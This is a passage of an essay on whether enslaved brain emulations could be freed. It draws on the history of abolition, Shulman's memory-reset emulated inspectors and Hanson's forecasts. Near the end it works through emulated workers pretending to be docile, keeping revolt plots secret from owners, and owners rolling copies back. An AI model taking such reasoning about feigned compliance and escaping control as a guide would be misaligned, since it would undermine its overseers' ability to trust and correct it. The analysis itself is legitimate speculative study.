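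Hidden workers might also report their owners. Suppose a firm hides 10,000 copies and each has one chance in 10,000 of getting a message out in a given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy succeeds that year is 63 percent. But copies tend to make the same choice, so either many will try or none will. In Hanson's example, the owner runs copies of himself, and they probably share his willingness to break the law. Kidnapped workers would be much more eager to talk, but their owner would control all communication out of the machine and could roll back anyone who tried. Their best chance might be free copies of the same person, who could recognise their work. An accountant's free copies, for example, might notice her phrasing in letters from a firm that had never hired her. Free copies would have a reason to look, because the hidden ones would be competing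 with them for jobs.

Encryption makes any inspection difficult. HavenCo had hoped to offer machines that kept customers' data encrypted even while processing it, so that the company couldn't see what its customers were doing. An inspector at a data centre with that technology would learn only that the computers were busy. A government could ban the technology, but free emulations would want it more than anyone, because it would stop the host from reading or copying their minds. They would have to give up much of that protection to let inspectors check that nobody nearby was a slave.

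Shulman's paper suggests a way around this, although he designed it for treaties on dangerous technology. Each country would contribute copies of people it trusted to a joint team of emulated inspectors, running inside a program whose code everyone could read. The inspectors could send out only short public messages, but any of them could report a violation. Their operators would regularly return them to an earlier saved state, so they would forget whatever else they had seen. They could then search a country's computers or an emulation's mind without exposing its secrets.

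The inspectors would repeatedly lose their memories. Most people would refuse this, so Shulman expects inspectors to come from families whose members don't mind. Governments would also have to agree to admit the inspectors, much as some once signed treaties that let British officers search their ships for slaves.

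## How slavery and serfdom ended, and whether emulations could expect the same

Britain could press other countries for search treaties only because it had given up the slave trade, which it had led. Historians disagree about why it did so. If slavery ended because it was no longer profitable, owned emulations would have to wait for freedom until owning them was unprofitable too. If it ended because a determined minority got lucky in politics, emulations would need similar allies and luck.

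### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery in the British Empire ended mainly because of economic interest. He thought that slavery had helped pay for British industry, but that by the nineteenth century industrialists wanted cheap sugar from anywhere and no longer had any use for colonies with a protected market. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Doctorate a Best-Seller Eight Decades After Publication* quotes his claim that the campaign against the planters was also "an attack on monopoly". He considered the end of the slave trade in 1807, of slavery in 1833 and of the sugar preference in 1846 "inseparable".

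The historian Seymour Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that Britain gave up the slave trade when the trade's potential was at its height, because the public had turned against it. Figures in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, support him. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. The decline came after the ban, when sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in 35 years while competing slave economies more than tripled theirs.

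Williams is more convincing about 1846, when Parliament gave way to the demand for cheaper sugar. It had protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies, at a cost to consumers of at least £5 million a year. But much of the cheaper sugar came from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil, so the change helped slaveholders abroad, and merchants could turn against colonial planters without turning against slavery.

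In *Without Consent or Contract*, Robert Fogel reached a conclusion about the United States similar to Drescher's, arguing that slavery in 1860 was efficient and profitable and that a political movement destroyed it. The price of slaves had risen steeply in the 1850s, which suggests that buyers expected many more years of earnings. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with less than 40 percent of the vote because three other candidates divided the rest. Critics have lowered Fogel's estimates of how productive gang labor was, but they have not shown that planters were losing money.

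Serfdom in Western Europe may have died out because it was no longer useful to landlords, as Domar suggested. The large Atlantic slave systems did not end for that reason. Judging by the arithmetic, owning emulations might be profitable in some trades. If it is, there is little historical reason to expect owners to give it up voluntarily.

### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's effort to suppress the slave trade as the most expensive moral policy that any modern state had pursued abroad. They estimate that it cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points of this, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09. Most of the cost was lost business. Britain lost 0.55 points from the slave trade and the goods that supplied it, and 0.54 from lower exports to the West Indies. The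 rest came from smaller losses such as higher sugar prices.

The estimate is rough. The separate items add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78, and the true cost would be lower if merchants found other uses for their ships and money. But even half the estimate would be a lot for a country to sacrifice for sixty years on behalf of foreigners. By comparison, untied development aid from rich countries averaged 0.23 percent of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died, mostly of disease off West Africa or in garrisons there. In proportion to population, that would be about 55,000 Americans when Kaufmann and Pape were writing.

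This achieved little for decades. Slavers changed flags to avoid searches, and ships still carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade ended only after Brazil and Cuba, under British pressure, enforced their own bans on imports. Boston Review rejects the view that the trade ended on its own with the rise of industrial capitalism, and gives much of the credit to treaties and the courts that enforced them.

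Some Britons opposed the slave trade knowing that ending it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against it even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1850 the House of Commons voted down a motion to withdraw the African squadron, which patrolled against the trade. A study by Gwee and Tan of votes on ending the patrols, described in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that ideology was the main reason for supporting them. The blog's author, who usually explains politics by people's interests, agrees.

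### A movement that might have failed

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was wrong, but few did anything about it. No one organised a national campaign until about fifteen years after Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset in 1772. According to Kaufmann and Pape, its organisers were mainly Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who did not belong to the established Church. These Dissenters saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy, and believed that God would punish England for it.

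The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent in the mid-1830s. They succeeded because the main parties were closely matched and needed their support. In 1807 the ruling elite wanted to repair its reputation, and in 1832 Dissenters helped the Whigs win an election and could demand emancipation in return. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that without these opportunities Britain would almost certainly not have paid so much.

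In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Brown argues that another accident, the American Revolution, turned a common dislike of slavery into a political cause. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the nation was still virtuous. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, their planters would also have strengthened the slaveholders' lobby.

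In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition might never have happened, and that slavery could have remained legal and common in rich industrial countries. The Netherlands is some evidence for this. It was wealthy and commercial, had almost no popular movement against slavery, and didn't free the slaves in Suriname until 1863, by which time Britain had freed the slaves in its own colonies and was pressing other countries to do the same.

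The evidence shows that the date of abolition depended on luck, but it is weaker on whether abolition would have come eventually. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, before Britain had banned the slave trade, and its legislators were mainly responding to a revolt.

### Revolt, flight and testimony

In August 1791, slaves in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted and burned plantations across the north of the colony. Slaves there made up nearly nine-tenths of the population, about half a million people. Two years later, French officials who needed soldiers against Britain and Spain declared them free, and the government in Paris then extended emancipation to every French colony. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control and restored slavery elsewhere in the Caribbean. Haitian troops and yellow fever destroyed the army, and Haiti became independent in 1804. No other slave revolt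 has both ended slavery and founded a lasting state.

The rebels had unusual advantages. The French Revolution had divided their owners, whom they greatly outnumbered. Rival empires were willing to arm them, and the disease killed European soldiers much faster than it killed the rebels. Rebels elsewhere usually lost, although a failed revolt could still change politics. At Christmas in 1831 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in Jamaica, organised a strike for wages that grew into a rising of tens of thousands of people. Soldiers and courts killed about 500 of them. White mobs then attacked missionaries and burned chapels, which outraged Dissenters in Britain, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833.

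Flight and testimony mattered more in the United States. Fugitives forced Northerners to decide whether to send people back, and during the Civil War hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union army, which W. E. B. Du Bois described in *Black Reconstruction* (1935) as a general strike against the Confederacy. About 180,000 Black men served in the army, most of them from slave states. In Britain, the former slave Olaudah Equiano published his autobiography in 1789, while Parliament was debating the trade, and toured the country to sell it. Frederick Douglass did the same for American readers half a century later. Owners found it much harder to claim that slaves were content when the public could meet former slaves.

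### Who received the compensation

When Britain freed about 800,000 slaves, it paid their owners £20 million, or £25 for each person. The payment helped to buy the consent of the slave-owning lobby, which had great influence in politics. *Capitalism and Slavery revisited* names the royal family, the Church of England and Barclays among the institutions implicated in the lobby, and quotes the historian Michael Taylor's view that it "was the establishment" rather than merely having the establishment's support.

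The freed people received no compensation. The law made most of them work for their former owners without pay as "apprentices" until 1838, so their labor formed part of the owners' compensation, and taxpayers funded the rest. According to Kaufmann and Pape, officials expected to need a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. In 2015 the Treasury finished repaying the debts that included the compensation loan.

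Elsewhere the freed people paid more directly. In 1825 France sent warships to Haiti and demanded 150 million francs for its former colonists in return for recognising Haitian independence, though it later cut the demand to 90 million. Russia's serfs became free in 1861, but most had to pay for the land they received, through state loans that ran for 49 years. The government cancelled the remaining payments from 1907, after peasants rioted.

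The United States compensated owners only in the District of Columbia, where loyal owners could claim up to $300 a person. Buying out the whole South, at about $800 for each of 3.95 million slaves, would have cost roughly $3.2 billion, or three-quarters of the country's yearly output. The £20 million Britain paid its slave owners was less than 6 percent of its yearly output. A British government could win a vote to buy the owners out, but an American one would have had to spend a much larger share of output and find owners willing to sell.

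Owned emulations might be cheap to buy out because low wages make ownership less valuable. If an owner earns $8 a year from each copy and interest is 10 percent, the right to that income is worth about $80. Compensating him for a million copies would cost $80 million. But a government that paid $80 per copy would give every owner a reason to start millions of copies before the deadline. Britain had required colonies to register slaves well before it passed its abolition act in 1833, so officials could check owners' claims for compensation. A government buying out emulations would need a similar register, or would have to pay for each template regardless of the number of copies.

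### Forced labour after abolition

Abolition was not permanent. According to the New York Review of Books, Drescher's later history of slavery includes the twentieth century's "reversion" to enormous systems of coerced labour. By 1944 more than seven million foreign workers, most of them forced, made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce. Soviet camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million people at their peak in the early 1950s, including the engineers in the prison laboratories.

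Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both had modern industry and millions of wage earners, so neither industry nor competition from free labour was enough to prevent forced labour. Germany turned to it when war had left its factories short of workers, much as Domar's model would predict, and the German system ended with military defeat. Soviet leaders released more than a million prisoners after Stalin died in 1953, and strikes in several camps that year made the remaining prisoners harder to manage. Officials had also complained that the camps cost more than they earned, but the state had kept the camps running for more than two decades.

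The latest official estimate is that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), by the International Labour Organization, the campaign group Walk Free and the UN's migration agency, gives this figure and also counts 22 million people in forced marriages. States imposed 3.9 million of the cases of forced labour, more than half of them through abuse of compulsory prison work. The forced labour total had risen by 2.7 million since 2016, although the three organisations present this as only a simple comparison of two estimates. More than half of all forced labour is in upper-middle-income or high-income countries.

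The most common way to coerce people is to withhold their wages, which happened to 36 percent of those in forced labour. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) still cites the 2021 figures of 17.3 million people in forced labour in the private economy and $63.9 billion in illegal profits a year, or about $3,700 per person. Hardly any government defends forced labour in principle, but it continues because victims are poor, in debt, or afraid of being deported.

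The ILO, Walk Free and IOM recommend remedies including unions, more inspectors, and enough income support for workers to refuse abusive jobs. An owned emulation would have trouble using any of them, since her owner could control whom she talked to and whether she ran.

### The forces that Hanson expects to last

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson reviews the slavery literature and lists forces that discourage slavery today. He could think of only two that encourage it, easier monitoring and easier prevention of escape. He concludes that slavery should keep declining if these trends continue in the same proportions, and he expects many of them to continue in an economy of emulations.

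| Force | What Hanson expects with emulations | Why it might not protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Moral censure and political coordination | present at first; attitudes may change | voters may not see emulations as people |
| Stronger nation-states | stronger still | a strong state can enforce ownership |
| Few wars | war stays rare | owners don't need captives when they can copy |
| Better credit markets | better still | falling wages can make debts permanent |
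| Increasing wealth | income per emulation falls | people at the bottom have often become slaves |
| Vulnerability to sabotage | matters more | owners can test workers and replay their work |
| More automation | advances | it may remove free jobs too |
| More complex jobs | more complex still | routine work may remain |
| Easier monitoring and prevention of escape | both get easier | these favour owners |

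The forces on Hanson's list affect whether people want to own workers and how easily they can. Strong states are the least reliable of these forces, because they have both ended slavery and brought forced labour back on an enormous scale. Increasing wealth stops helping if it goes to hardware owners. Hanson suggests that poor emulations could stay free by running slowly, but this helps only if the law already treats them as free.

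His best evidence is about the beginning, when the first volunteers would be high earners in a world that forbids slavery. He admits he can't offer much assurance that attitudes will stay the same after that.

### Rebellion by copies

Hanson also warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property could make a revolt more likely, because slaves have fewer ties to the people they would be fighting. He compared an upload revolt to short people killing all the tall people overnight. Short people could probably do it, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions.

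Caplan, who expects owners to select for docility, sees little danger of revolt. He may well be right about an ordinary copy of a well-chosen template, but owners could choose a template badly. Suppose 5 percent of the people they select are only pretending to be docile. If a million workers were all different people, about 50,000 of them would be potential rebels. If they were all copies of one person, there would be a 95 percent chance of no rebels and a 5 percent chance of a million. If owners used 20 templates, there would be about a 64 percent chance that all the copies of at least one template were pretending.

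Those million workers would also keep a secret more easily than human slaves did. In 1800 an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel planned a revolt in Richmond, Virginia, but two slaves told their owner about it and the state hanged more than twenty men. Copies of one person would be less likely to disagree about whether to inform, though if one of them was inclined to confess, the others probably would be too.

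Keeping a plot secret would not be enough to win. The rebels in Saint-Domingue could hide in the mountains and eat what they grew, whereas emulations would need somebody to keep supplying electricity. An owner who uncovered a plot could restore everyone to a state saved before it began, but the same people in the same circumstances would eventually have the same idea again unless he changed the template or the conditions. Emulations would be in a much stronger position if they already ran the power stations, and Hanson forecasts that they would eventually do nearly all the work.

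Fear of revolt can lead owners to accept abolition even if no revolt succeeds. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II told Moscow's nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to do it from below. Owners who believed Caplan would not fear a revolt by emulations, so this fear would do less to free emulations than it did to free serfs.

### Allies, witnesses and rival workers

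Slaves had no vote in Britain, so abolition there depended on free allies. Some 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and more than a million signed petitions against slavery in 1833. According to *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012), people petitioned and stopped buying slave-grown produce mostly because they felt their own nation was complicit, rather than out of sympathy for people everywhere. If voters feel the same way about emulations, they will campaign against owners in their own country and against products made with emulated labor that are sold there, and care less about emulations held abroad.

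Free copies of an enslaved emulation could publicise her enslavement as well as recognise her work. If a well-known accountant's stolen copies were working for somebody else, she and her children could give interviews about it.

Testimony from owned copies would be harder to trust than a fugitive slave's. A Victorian audience could meet Frederick Douglass and judge him. An owner could ask a thousand copies whether they were happy, roll back those who said no, and publish the other answers. Once people knew this was possible, they would have good reason to ignore anything an owned emulation said in its owner's favour. They might also ignore an escaped copy's complaints if the owner claimed that someone had edited her to hate him. Witnesses would be convincing only if there were an independent record of their saved states.

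Free workers have sometimes opposed slavery out of self-interest. Many white Northerners in the 1850s supported the Free Soil movement, which wanted to keep slavery out of the western territories, because they did not want to compete with slaves. Free emulations would have the same motive in trades where coercion made owned workers cheaper. But Free Soil voters often didn't want Black neighbours either. In an 1857 election, Oregon's voters rejected slavery and, by a larger margin, voted to bar free Black people from settling there. Human workers who expected to lose their jobs to emulations might similarly prefer banning all emulations to freeing them. In the Sentience Institute's survey, more people wanted to ban sentient AI than to give it rights.

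Religion could also work against emulations. Dissenters led the British campaign against slavery, but in 1845 Baptists in the American South formed their own convention because Northern Baptists would not appoint slaveholders as missionaries. Some legislators who now want to deny personhood to machines give religious reasons.

### Whether there would be time

Britain's antislavery campaign took 20 years to end the slave trade and 46 years to win emancipation, counting from the founding of its London committee in 1787. It lost repeated votes in Parliament before 1807. Even if a bill to free emulations took only a year to pass, the number of owned emulations could grow from 1,000 to about four million in that time if the economy doubled every month.

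Caplan argues that delay makes reform less likely, because treating emulations more kindly gets more expensive as their economy expands. The total cost would rise, but voters would probably care more about the cost as a share of income, as British voters could. In an economy that doubled monthly, giving up 1.78 percent of income, Kaufmann and Pape's estimate for Britain, would set a country back by about 18 hours of growth. A law that reduced the growth rate would be more dangerous. If abolition slowed growth by the same 1.78 percent, a rival country that kept slavery would be 16 percent larger after a year. Voters might accept that too, though less willingly if the rival was hostile. If owned workers are generally less productive than free ones, abolition would cost the country nothing.

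Free emulations could organise much faster than human voters. At a thousand times human speed, they could fit 46 years of campaigning into 17 days. But they would still need human legislators, judges and police to act on their decisions, and six months in a human legislature would feel to them like 500 years. Owners could also use fast emulations to lobby and to draft contracts that avoided each new law.

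Speed therefore favours whichever rules are in force when the first emulations start work. Britain had decades to correct its mistake, and was still recognisably the same country at the end of them. MacAskill argues in the same book that a new technology could lock in one society's values for a very long time. If emulations began as free citizens with votes, even weighted votes, would-be owners would have to take those rights away from people who could respond within hours. Reformers would have to overcome an industry that had grown several thousandfold in a year if emulations began as property.

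### Would obedient workers campaign for themselves?

Leaders of slave revolts were often skilled and trusted. Toussaint Louverture, the main leader in Saint-Domingue, had worked as a coachman and had been free for years before the revolt. Sharpe could read and preached to other slaves, and Gabriel was a blacksmith whose owner hired him out in the city. An owner who wanted emulations for complex jobs would look for people with similar abilities, and might face similar revolts. An owner who chose the most docile people to emulate would probably exclude most of the potential leaders, along with most of the writers who might contradict him as Douglass contradicted slave owners.

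Others could still act for docile emulations. In 1833, the year it voted for emancipation, Parliament also limited the working hours of children in textile mills, although children had no votes and their parents often needed the wages. Legislators have also protected animals from cruelty for two centuries, though animals cannot ask for protection. These laws improved the treatment of children and animals but did not end child labor or the ownership of animals. Reformers might similarly win docile emulations protection from pain but not from being sold.

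Abolitionists would have more trouble if emulated workers really were content. American slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happy, and Frederick Douglass and others proved them wrong, but an owner of carefully selected emulations might be telling the truth. He could even let them petition to remain his property, though ten million signatures from copies of one woman would be close to a single opinion. Legislators would have to take that into account and decide whether the copies' contentment justifies keeping them as property, given that nobody can guarantee they will stay content or that their next owner will be kind.

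The British example suggests that a campaign against owning emulations might not depend on what the emulations wanted. Kaufmann and Pape found that abolitionists were trying to reform their own country morally more than responding to the slaves' demands. People with similar motives might oppose owning emulations, however contented the emulations were, because of what it did to owners and to everyone who bought the work. But a movement that cared mainly about its own society could be satisfied with a law that ended ownership by switching the emulations off.
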